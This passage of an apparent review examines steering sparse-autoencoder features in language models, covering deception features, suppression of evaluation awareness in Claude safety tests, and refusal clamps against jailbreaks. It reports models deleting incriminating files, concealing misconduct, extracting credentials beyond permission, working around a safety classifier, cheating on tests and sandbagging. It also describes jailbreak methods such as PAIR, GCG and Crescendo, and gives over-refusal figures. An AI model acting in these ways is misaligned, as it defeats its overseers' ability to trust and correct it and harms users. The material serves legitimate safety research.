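| Claimed experience after the three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity of answers, rated 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias of answers, rated 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Suppressing the deception and role-play features gave more truthful answers than amplifying them in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. Berg and colleagues infer that the features may track honesty in general. They argue that if models were only performing when they claimed to have experiences, amplifying these features should have produced more such claims. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the models are instead performing when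 they deny having experiences. Berg and colleagues do not conclude that the models are conscious, and they allow that a model might imitate human self-description without representing it as role-play.

The truthfulness check is limited in three ways. It compares suppression with amplification and not with the unsteered model, so the difference could come from suppression making Llama more truthful or from amplification making it less truthful. The judge labeled each answer either truthful or deceptive, so honest mistakes counted as deception. The paper also doesn't report results for random features steered at the same strength, which would have shown how much any steering reduces factual accuracy.

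The answers given under amplification suggest another explanation. Llama described itself as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and its words as a fabrication. Amplification may have made the model write about pretense, much as the Golden Gate Bridge clamp made Claude write about the bridge. When the model is asked whether it is conscious, writing about pretense amounts to a denial. This would not explain why the model claimed experience so often under suppression, but without the rate for the unsteered model, it is unclear how much suppression increased those claims.

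Developers train many models to deny being conscious, so suppression might also have weakened the effects of that training. Berg and colleagues tested this with requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and suppression left the ratings at or near the bottom of the scale. Suppression therefore doesn't seem to remove trained restrictions in general, but the researchers say they can't rule out that it partially interferes with the trained denial of consciousness.

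Kaiser and Enderby (2026) also tested whether the denials are truthful in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models, ranging from 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to detect a model's underlying beliefs from its activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This doesn't refute the steering result, which depended on a special prompt, but it counts against the idea that models routinely hide a belief in their own experience.

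The two steering studies are hard to reconcile if the features control honesty. Both lowered the "tactical deception and misdirection methods" feature in Llama 3.3 70B. In Berg and colleagues' study, this made the model claim to be conscious. DeLeeuw and colleagues lowered the feature further, and the model still lied about being a Snail. The feature can clearly change what Llama writes about itself, but whether it has any role in lying is much less certain.

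### Writing about deception and deceiving

A feature for the topic of deception activates on text about deception, such as a detective story or a warning about fraud. A feature involved in deceiving would activate when the model itself states something false despite having the information to correct it, and changing the feature would change whether the model does so. A single feature could do both, but labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they mostly provide evidence about the first. A successful lie usually contains no sign that it is one, so a statement like "I am a Liberal" looks the same from an honest player and a dishonest one.

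That sentence could be the basis of a good test. Researchers could have a model play the same game many times, sometimes as a Liberal and sometimes as the Fascist Leader, and record how often it claims to be a Liberal. In an invented example, the unsteered model makes the claim in 98 percent of games where it is true and 90 percent where it is false. Suppressing a feature lowers the false claims to 30 percent. If the true claims also fall, to 38 percent, then

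(90 − 30) − (98 − 38) = 0

and the feature merely makes the model less likely to say it is a Liberal. If the true claims stay at 97 percent, the difference is 60 − 1 = 59 points, and the clamp has specifically reduced lying.

The researchers would also need to confirm that the model can state its real role when nothing depends on the answer, because confusion about the rules also produces false claims. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that small models were often confused about their role. The researchers should measure the lie rate and the share of garbled answers over many samples, and check that the effect carries over to lies outside the game.

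Comparison with random features is especially important because disturbing a model in almost any way can sometimes expose what it is concealing. Earlier work found that random noise in a model's weights or activations can recover abilities the model had been told to hide. The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* builds on this work and tests whether features for deception or for awareness of being tested are better than random ones at revealing sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Leaving out gibberish answers changed the post's results, which is another reason to report such answers separately.

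### Choosing features by behavior

If labels mainly describe topics, researchers can instead choose features by comparing what a model does when it deceives and when it doesn't. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, another forum post, uses a public version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Features that differ between concealment and confession are better candidates than features found by searching labels for "deception". But a confession uses different words from a denial, so some of the 43 may respond to the wording. Only an intervention can show whether any of them causes the concealment.

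*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) applies a similar idea to sycophancy. It grades responses from −3 (opposing sycophancy) through neutral to +3 and trains simple classifiers on selected features to tell the levels apart. To reduce sycophancy, it either sets the associated features to zero or steers activations away from their directions. As with negative clamps, success from steering away would be weaker evidence of what caused the sycophancy than success from zeroing.

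Choosing features more carefully helps with steering in general. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench benchmark when a supervised procedure chose and labeled the features. This suggests that poor labels may explain some of the failures in *The Secret Agenda*. However, AxBench scores whether a concept appears in the text, and making a concept appear with a topic feature is easier than making a model stop lying.

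Accurate detection doesn't guarantee control either, as an experiment on hallucination shows. Hallucination is related to deception, but a hallucinating model may not have the right answer. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino trained a dictionary for Qwen3.6-27B and looked for features that separate entities the model knows from those it doesn't. Given one known and one unknown entity, the best feature ranked them correctly about 81 percent of the time. A simple classifier without a dictionary scored 89 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with several features induced hallucinations and did not make the model better at judging what it knew.

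## Clamping features in pre-release safety tests of Claude

The clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet were demonstrations. From September 2025, Anthropic used similar interventions to check the results of its safety tests before releasing a model. It reported them in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a new model. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

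Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that scenarios designed to tempt it into wrongdoing looked like tests, and then behaved well. If the good behavior depends on recognizing the test, the results overstate how safely the model will act in ordinary use. Researchers can make a scenario more realistic, but the model may still recognize it as a test. Steering lets them weaken that recognition without changing the scenario.

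These interventions subtract a fixed amount of a direction from the activation at every token, so they are not strictly clamps. OpenAI's researchers used the same method to lower the toxic persona feature. Because the subtraction also acts on tokens where a feature was inactive, it can push the model off-distribution, as a negative clamp can. Anthropic has used directions from both dictionary features and dense steering.

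### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through fine-tuning. They used it to compare an early snapshot with the finished model. On prompts that test for misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation increased most. Their activation barely changed on ordinary documents. One of these features activates on false statements and invented terms and makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely.

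The group then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were dictionary features, of which four had risen during training and six were for themes such as fantasy, hypothetical situations and living in a simulation. The other four were dense vectors, each computed from a single pair of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described a scenario as fictional and the second described the same scenario as real. In another, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the second described it as just having a conversation.

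The main test used 100 "honeypots", invented workplace scenarios in which the model could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers also ran two other tests, in which the model could sabotage research or take part in a financial crime.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
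|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most directions either raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots to between 1 and 5 percent or had no effect. For comparison, the group suppressed ten random dictionary features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently strong disturbance makes the model misbehave. The evidence applies only to the dictionary features, because the researchers didn't scale the dense vectors to the same length.

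The effect is still modest. Eight misaligned actions in 100 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent, and the highest rate came from the most effective of 14 directions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions on about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the sabotage prompts without steering. Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it. An earlier snapshot supports the second conclusion, because suppressing the same directions made it misbehave more than the finished model and, in some cases, more than Claude Sonnet 4.

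In one honeypot, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to expose the leak, but a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without a record. Claude normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the dense vector that contrasts testing with conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect the model's behavior without appearing in its text. However, the steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning, which is unusual for misaligned actions that arise without steering. The researchers acknowledge that the steering may have pushed it to take every available action or damaged its reasoning.

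The researchers also suppressed the directions during automated audits, in which another model invents a scenario, plays the other characters over many turns and rates the result. These audits used 50 scenarios and a lower steering strength. Suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content, or the dense vector that contrasts fiction with reality, increased several kinds of concerning behavior. The strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one scenario, the steered model trained a content filter on private user data marked "do not use". In another, it ran a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo and kept maximizing production after learning that runoff was poisoning villagers. The extra misbehavior consisted of going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and the researchers saw no sign of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. No direction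 made the model behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did unsteered.

It is less clear what the strongest feature represents. Anthropic considers whether a direction might combine awareness of tests with ethical behavior, but thinks this less likely because none of the features seems to encode good or bad conduct. However, a feature that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" may also help the model notice that a request is improper, in a test or outside one. The user data example is some evidence against this, since the steered model wrote that it was violating the data policy and went ahead anyway.

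The researchers also checked whether the features predict behavior without steering. They sampled ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of the features that had risen in training predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness, at least as measured by these features, seems to explain a small part of the variation in behavior.

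### Dense directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the experiment with dense vectors only. The researchers compared four such vectors with control vectors built from pairs of similar but irrelevant sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. They set the strength to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the highest setting that kept garbled output negligible.

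One vector, which again contrasts testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated audits. The other three vectors and the controls had much less effect. Anthropic gives the sizes of these effects only in charts, but reports that the steered model showed misaligned behavior more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mostly from cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less.

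Results on other tests barely changed. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail. Cooperation with deceiving users and sycophancy also stayed near zero. The group also suppressed evaluation awareness, and separately refusal, while the model answered practical biology questions. The model's accuracy didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that it was deliberately scoring low.

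The near-zero blackmail rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the steering didn't fully remove the model's recognition of the test. The researchers measured what remained with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They applied it to 50 random tokens from each blackmail response, and counted the model as aware if any description mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated written mentions of testing, but the internal rate stayed fairly high. Part of that rate may come from the oracle's own mistakes. If it wrongly mentioned a test on 1 percent of tokens, independently each time, it would flag

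1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent of responses from a model with no awareness at all.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognizes misuse, and it would do this with real requests too. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, remarked that the second explanation shouldn't be so difficult to test. One way would be to suppress the vector on misuse attempts that the model believes are real. If cooperation still rose, the vector would have to do more than represent a belief about tests.

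In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The experiment used three dense vectors, each built by contrasting two sets of prompts. The sets differed in whether an agent recognizes a test, whether someone is monitoring its outputs, or whether it behaves differently when observed. The controls and strength were the same as for Claude Opus 4.6.

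Misaligned behavior again rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse, but stayed below the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly because of small changes in the grader's ratings, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The card is inconsistent about how many vectors contributed to the increase. In one passage it attributes the increase to all three, but in another it groups some of them with the random controls as having smaller or insignificant effects.

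The researchers also estimated how often the model recognizes tests without steering, using both its written text and descriptions of its activations. They found signs of awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in the audits, after excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, and most of that awareness did not appear in the written text. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the share was about 0.3 percent, or seven turns out of about 2,700. This gap is why suppression experiments are worth doing. The group also built a dense vector to detect evaluation awareness, using prompts that did or didn't mention a test, but it agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Vectors computed in this way may capture only part of what the model represents about being tested, so the steering experiments probably miss some of the effect of test awareness on behavior.

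Later models still often recognized tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's release, Anthropic found more written evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Claude Mythos Preview, though data from an external auditing tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant and said the model did not always put this awareness into words. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

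### Emotion directions and destructive actions

The Mythos Preview card also uses steering to investigate a fault the researchers had already seen. Early versions sometimes took destructive actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with the model, such as overwriting a colleague's work, deleting files without being asked, or changing a live database when the user had only asked a question about it.

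The researchers collected real transcripts of such sessions, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. They repeated this while steering with dictionary features and two kinds of dense direction. Emotion vectors came from the model's activations on stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, and persona vectors from prompts that assign it different personalities. Three groups of directions had reliable effects, and all three were dense:

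- Positive emotions, such as peaceful and relaxed, increased destructive actions.
- Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, reduced them.
- Persona vectors for careful thinking, such as perfectionist, cautious and analytical, also reduced them.

The effects seem to come from changes in how much Claude deliberates. Claude took fewer destructive actions when it first reasoned in a separate thinking step, and the directions that reduced these actions also made such a step more likely. Anthropic suspects an analogy with people, in whom negative feelings are associated with rumination and a weaker sense of agency.

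Activations in unsteered sessions are consistent with the steering results. Positive emotion vectors were more active before a destructive action than before a thinking step in otherwise similar sessions, and the negative and careful directions were less active. This makes it less likely that the effects come only from the artificial state that steering creates. However, Anthropic reports each effect as the difference between steering toward a direction and steering away from it, so a reader can't tell how much steering in either direction changed the model's normal behavior. The card describes no random controls for this experiment.

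### The dispute over what emotion vectors measure

Another part of the card appears to conflict with the association between negative emotion and less destructive behavior. When Mythos Preview failed repeatedly at a task, a vector for desperation became more active, and its activity dropped once the model found a way to cheat the test.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the card leaves this tension unresolved. She considers two hypotheses. One is that the model has internal states that function like emotions and cause its behavior. The other is that it represents its situation, such as how narrow its options are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. If so, vectors built from emotional stories would pick up part of this representation, because people describe situations in emotional language, and steering with them would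 sometimes work even though emotion isn't the cause.

Peiris thinks the second hypothesis explains the findings with one mechanism. An agent with no way forward resembles the desperate characters in the training text, and the resemblance ends when it finds any solution, honest or not. An agent with a clear path and the right tools resembles a confident character, which would explain why positive vectors are associated with rash action. She also points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism a personality trait, yet both made the model more careful. One would expect this if both moved the model into a situation associated with caution.

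Her strongest evidence comes from earlier experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering toward desperation made the model cheat more, but its text showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from calm also increased cheating, and the text became agitated, with capitalized interjections and an open statement of the intent to cheat. If the vectors worked by creating an emotional state, one would expect the model to sound desperate when steered toward desperation.

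The tension is not a contradiction, because desperation, frustration and paranoia are different emotions, and cheating on a test is different from deleting someone's files. Peiris replies that a theory that assigns a new emotion to each kind of misbehavior becomes hard to falsify. That is fair, but "situation" is at least as flexible a term, and she would need to name the situation in advance to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

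She proposes tests that could separate the hypotheses. In two sessions, early versions of Mythos Preview covered up their own misconduct. One version made a forbidden configuration change that erased itself after running. Another came across the answer it had been told not to look up, submitted it, and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic analyzed both sessions with dictionary features and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but it reported no emotion vector results for these sessions. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most worrying behavior. Applying the dictionary to the failed tasks would also show whether features for cheating became active before the desperation vector rose.

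Steering away from a calm direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, so steering toward calm seems a sensible defense against cheating. In Mythos Preview, however, steering toward the neighboring directions for peaceful and relaxed made destructive actions more common. The results come from two different models, but they suggest that steering to reduce one kind of misbehavior can increase another.

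### Rule-breaking features that can stop rule-breaking

Anthropic used dictionary features differently in the Mythos Preview tests. It sampled transcripts during training and flagged those in which features for deception, unsafe behavior or similar concepts were unusually active. It used these flags to find problems and never trained the model on the activations. The flagged features often showed that the model registered the nature of a forbidden action while carrying it out. Anthropic later reported the same finding for Mythos 5.

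In one session, a user asked Claude to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but Claude lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that Claude had managed to do this before, Claude searched the system for credentials and then tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout the session, and peaked when Claude proposed tools for reading that memory.

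The researchers resampled the session at a range of steering strengths. The memory search became rarer when they lowered this feature, as expected, but also when they raised it. With the feature lowered, Claude didn't consider the search and pursued the task by ordinary means. With it raised, Claude increasingly stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on, well before the steering was strong enough to garble the text.

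In some other settings, for which Anthropic doesn't show data, moderately increasing a feature's activation made the misaligned action more common, but a stronger increase reversed the effect. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the forbidden act and its badness, so a small increase mainly makes the act more salient, while a large one makes its badness salient enough to trigger a refusal.

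An invented example shows how the two roles can produce a peak. Suppose the model takes an action only if it thinks of it and then doesn't refuse:

P(action) = P(thinks of it) × (1 − P(refuses, having thought of it))

| Feature strength | Thinks of the action | Refuses, having thought of it | Takes the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Low | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Medium | 70% | 20% | 56% |
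| High | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

Testing only the two extremes would show that the action is rare at both, but would miss the peak between them. Suppression can also backfire in this example. When a request alone drives the feature high, the model nearly always refuses. If a developer decides the feature is bad and lowers it partway, the refusals mostly disappear while the idea remains, and the action becomes almost six times as common.

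Complete suppression would avoid that peak, and it did stop the search in the credentials session. However, a model that no longer represents code as risky may be unable to warn a user about risky code. A given subtraction also may not suppress the feature completely on every input, because the feature's natural activation varies from token to token.

The evidence for Anthropic's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. To support the idea that the feature has disapproval built in, the researchers compared its direction with their emotion vectors. The ten closest were all negative and intense, led by hateful, disgusted and enraged. But the cosine similarity for these three was only 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2 percent of the squared length of the feature's direction. Peiris suggests making the same comparison for the concealment features, to show whether they also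 carry disapproval. If they don't, raising them might not cause a refusal.

Features with bad-sounding names can also be active when the model doesn't treat its behavior as wrong. In another session, a safety classifier blocked Claude from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and Claude planned to leave a place where the user could add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active as it wrote the plan. Descriptions of its activations, however, indicated that it treated the workaround as legitimate, so the features reflected the act of getting around a check rather than a judgment that this was wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt too, and Claude then wrote a clean script.

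Even a well-chosen setting may not suit later versions of a model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during fine-tuning, and that the size of the shift in a feature's activation did little to predict its effect when steered. Most of these experiments used early versions of Mythos Preview, which took destructive actions more often than the released model. A developer would have to measure the peak again on each new snapshot before relying on it.

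## Clamping refusal features to resist jailbreaks

When Anthropic raised a risky-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview, the model began to decline an unsafe task. A developer could keep such a clamp on all the time to make the model refuse more jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and EleutherAI tested this defense in a paper published in November 2024. Raising one refusal feature made a small model refuse more harmful requests, but the model also refused many harmless ones and lost much of its ability in mathematics and general knowledge. Two methods from 2026 choose features more carefully and preserve more of the model's ability.

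### Choosing one feature in Phi-3 Mini

The researchers used Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft that already had extensive safety training. They trained a TopK dictionary of 24,576 features on about two billion tokens, mostly web text with some conversations and jailbreak prompts. Only 32 features could be active on each token.

To find candidate features, the researchers asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. The model refused, and they kept the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each one to the same high value while the model responded to a random sample of 250 prompts from WildGuard. This test set mixes safe and unsafe requests, many phrased as role-play or hypothetical scenarios.

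Without a clamp, the model refused 57.5 percent of the unsafe prompts in the sample. Clamping raised that rate for only 13 of the 52 features, and for four of those the increase was less than a percentage point. A feature's activity during a refusal is therefore weak evidence that clamping it will produce refusals.

Clamping the strongest feature raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 97 percent, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 6 to 65 percent. The runner-up reached 84 percent on unsafe prompts and 18 percent on safe ones. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests, was 52 points with no clamp, 66 with the runner-up and 32 with the strongest feature. O'Brien and colleagues chose the strongest feature for their main experiments, so their headline results come from a feature that made the model refuse more prompts of both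 kinds.

### Results at two strengths

The main experiments compared a lower and a higher clamp on this feature. A classifier from WildGuard's creators counted refusals on the full WildGuard test. XSTest measured over-refusal with safe questions that sound dangerous. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, measured mathematical reasoning.

The researchers also ran Crescendo, an automated attack in which GPT-4o plays a user who begins with innocent questions and works toward a harmful request over at most ten turns. They ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics and counted an attack as successful if the model complied in at least one turn.

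| Measure | No steering | Lower clamp | Higher clamp | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58% | 91% | 96% | 70% |
| Multi-turn attack success | 56% | 43% | 33% | 29% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6% | 41% | 68% | 18% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 22% | 36% | 46% | 55% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69% | 59% | 36% | 68% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 83% | 70% | 36% | 84% |

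Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so false refusals are a bigger problem than they appear to be in the table. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and that the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rates as it did on WildGuard. With the lower clamp, it would refuse about 32 more of the harmful requests and about 3,400 more of the 9,900 harmless ones. Real users probably write fewer prompts that resemble jailbreaks, so there would be fewer false refusals, but even a tenth as many would annoy many people.

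Refusals did not cause the lower scores on MMLU and GSM8K, since the researchers found none on those tests. Clamping an unrelated philosophy feature also lowered the scores.

The last column shows a much simpler defense, a system prompt that tells the model to be responsible and not to give in when users repeat a request. It hardly affected the model's abilities and had the lowest average success rate for multi-turn attacks. On WildGuard, however, it was weaker than the clamps, and it made the model refuse more of XSTest's safe questions. Its effect varied by topic. The success rate fell from 80 to 8 percent for attacks seeking malware instructions but rose from 88 to 97 percent for those seeking a Molotov cocktail recipe.

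The multi-turn figures are less reliable than the others. An appendix lists an average multi-turn attack success rate of 71 percent, instead of 29 percent, for what appears to be the same system prompt, with identical single-turn scores. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to the difficulty of using a language model as a judge. This 42-point difference is larger than the 23-point reduction from the higher clamp, so the multi-turn results can't establish which defense is better.

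Clamping the runner-up feature had milder effects on the full tests. At the higher clamp strength, it raised refusals to 79 percent on unsafe WildGuard prompts and 19 percent on safe ones. GSM8K accuracy fell only to 77 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell to 58 percent. Clamping both features at that strength raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 99 percent, but the model also refused 90 percent of safe prompts and solved only 8 percent of GSM8K problems.

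### Automated attacks

The researchers tested two other attacks. In the first, PAIR, a language model writes a jailbreak, another judges whether it worked, and the writer model revises it accordingly. PAIR succeeded 91 percent of the time against the original model, 41 percent with the lower clamp and 10 percent with the higher one, while weak clamps made almost no difference.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends a string of seemingly random tokens to a harmful request, using the model's gradients to find tokens that make it begin its reply with "Sure". Clamping the two best features together, at no more than half the higher strength, cut GCG's success rate from 54 to 3 percent. MMLU accuracy fell from 69 to 62 percent, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. This was the best trade-off in the study. However, the researchers optimized the strings against the unclamped model, so the result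 doesn't show how well the clamp would work against an attacker who knew about it.

Such strings can also fail for reasons unrelated to refusal. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted dictionaries into six open models without clamping any feature, and passed on only the reconstruction, without the error term. The median success rate of GCG fell from 55 to 19 percent, and that of BEAST, a similar attack that doesn't need gradients, from 19 to 10 percent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the attacker had optimized the strings against the model with the dictionary inserted, so these figures may overstate the protection against an informed attacker.

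In Gemma 2 9B, strings optimized against the original model succeeded less often when the dictionary discarded more information. They succeeded 1 percent of the time when the dictionary used about 11 features per token and 21 percent when it used 310. O'Brien and colleagues added the error term back, so lost information can't explain their GCG result. But clamping also disturbs the activations. Clamping random features to the same strength would show how much of the protection comes from that disturbance alone.

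### The Llama replication

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with a new dictionary. Clamping the better of two features at the strength they highlight raised the refusal rate from 60 to 80 percent on unsafe WildGuard prompts and from 3 to 12 percent on safe ones. MMLU accuracy fell from 68 to 59 percent and GSM8K accuracy from 79 to 61 percent.

The main text also reports that Llama refused 60.65 percent of XSTest's safe questions under this clamp, but the appendix gives 8 percent. The higher figure is probably a copying error, because 60.65 is also the GSM8K score in the same row. If so, the clamp did not make Llama refuse more of these questions.

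Clamping looks more favorable at a weaker setting than at the highlighted one. At the weaker setting, Llama refused 73 percent of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 7 percent of safe ones, scored 66 percent on MMLU, and scored slightly above its original result on GSM8K. One step beyond the highlighted setting, refusals of unsafe prompts rose by only two points, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 61 to 7 percent. MMLU did not show a comparable drop, so a developer would have to tune the clamp carefully and test several abilities.

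### CC-Delta: comparing a request with and without its disguise

O'Brien and colleagues chose features that were active when a model refused. In February 2026, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich introduced CC-Delta, which instead looks for features that a jailbreak changes (*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*).

The method uses "wrapper" jailbreaks, which leave the harmful request intact and surround it with other text, such as instructions to play a villain. This makes it possible to compare the same words in two contexts. For each feature i and each pair of prompts, the researchers compute

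δ_i = (mean f_i on the request alone) − (mean f_i on the same words inside the jailbreak)

Averaging over only the request's words keeps the wrapper's vocabulary from affecting the comparison. The researchers discard features that change in more than 95 percent of the pairs, since these probably respond to the general format of jailbreaks. Of the remaining features, they keep those that shift consistently in one direction, according to a statistical test corrected for the large number of features, and rank them by the size of the typical shift relative to its variation.

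During generation, the method moves the selected features back toward their values on the plain request:

x′ = x + α Σ Δ_i · d_i

Here Δ_i is the average of δ_i over all pairs, and α sets the strength. The top-ranked feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about legal limits to free speech. Its average activation was 11.9 on plain requests and 2.7 on the same requests inside a jailbreak, so its Δ is about 9.2. All of the top 25 features in Llama were weaker inside the jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues similarly found that successful jailbreaks weaken refusal features.

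CC-Delta adds a single vector that developers can compute in advance. Like the steering in Anthropic's safety tests, it is not strictly a clamp. Developers use the dictionary only to choose the vector's direction. This makes the method fast, since running the dictionary on each token took 13 to 29 times as long as adding the vector.

To test that contribution, Assogba and colleagues used four open models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to compare CC-Delta with a dense vector computed from the same kind of prompt pairs. They selected features using five wrapper attacks, then tested on those five and seven others. Six of the unseen attacks rewrite the request completely, for example by attributing it to an expert. The researchers scored safety from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less usable harmful content in the answers to jailbreak prompts. They also measured MMLU,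 fluency, and how well the models followed precise instructions such as a word limit.

CC-Delta had a better trade-off between safety and ability than the dense vector on unseen attacks in all four models. On familiar attacks, the dense vector did better in Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary's advantage therefore seems greatest when an attack differs from the examples, which is the more important case for a defense.

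The researchers also tested the procedure in Llama with parts removed. The trade-off got worse when they compared whole prompts instead of matching words, and when they ranked features by average shift without the statistical filter. With both parts removed, safety was high but the model's abilities collapsed. Good results often required tens to hundreds of features, which the researchers suggest is why earlier work with only a few features did poorly.

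CC-Delta mainly reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, while its MMLU scores usually changed little. This is a plausible side effect of weakening jailbreaks, because jailbreak wrappers work by giving the model instructions to follow. The method also seems to cause relatively little over-refusal. On OR-Bench, a large test of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, compliance fell more slowly than instruction following as safety rose.

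### REINS: suppressing the harmful answer and adding a refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) starts from the idea that strengthening refusal features may not be enough if the features that support a harmful answer remain active. Its method therefore suppresses those features as well as strengthening the refusal features.

To find the features to suppress, REINS lets the model begin its answer to a prompt without steering. It then uses attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to those first words, and sets the largest contributors to zero throughout the final answer. REINS selects features separately for each prompt because a money-laundering plan and a phishing email, for example, depend on different features.

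The features to strengthen are the same for every prompt. The researchers average each feature's activation over a small set of refusals and compare it with two other averages:

Δ = (mean on refusals) − max(mean on neutral answers, mean on harmful answers)

In an invented example, a feature that averages 3.0 on refusals, 0.5 on neutral answers and 1.2 on harmful ones has Δ = 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. A feature for polite openings that averages 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0 has Δ = 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1, so the method would ignore it or barely change it. REINS adds an amount proportional to Δ during the first part of the answer, where the model settles on refusing or complying.

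Ding and colleagues tested this on 900 harmful requests with plausible disguises. One asks how to make a large cash donation to a film's crowdfunding campaign look like many small contributions, which is money laundering. They tested drafts of the prompts on Qwen3.5-4B-Base and revised them until most produced harmful answers. The benchmark is therefore especially hard for this model, which also has no safety fine-tuning.

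| Method | Harmful answers | Refusals | Garbled answers | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, adapted | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% |
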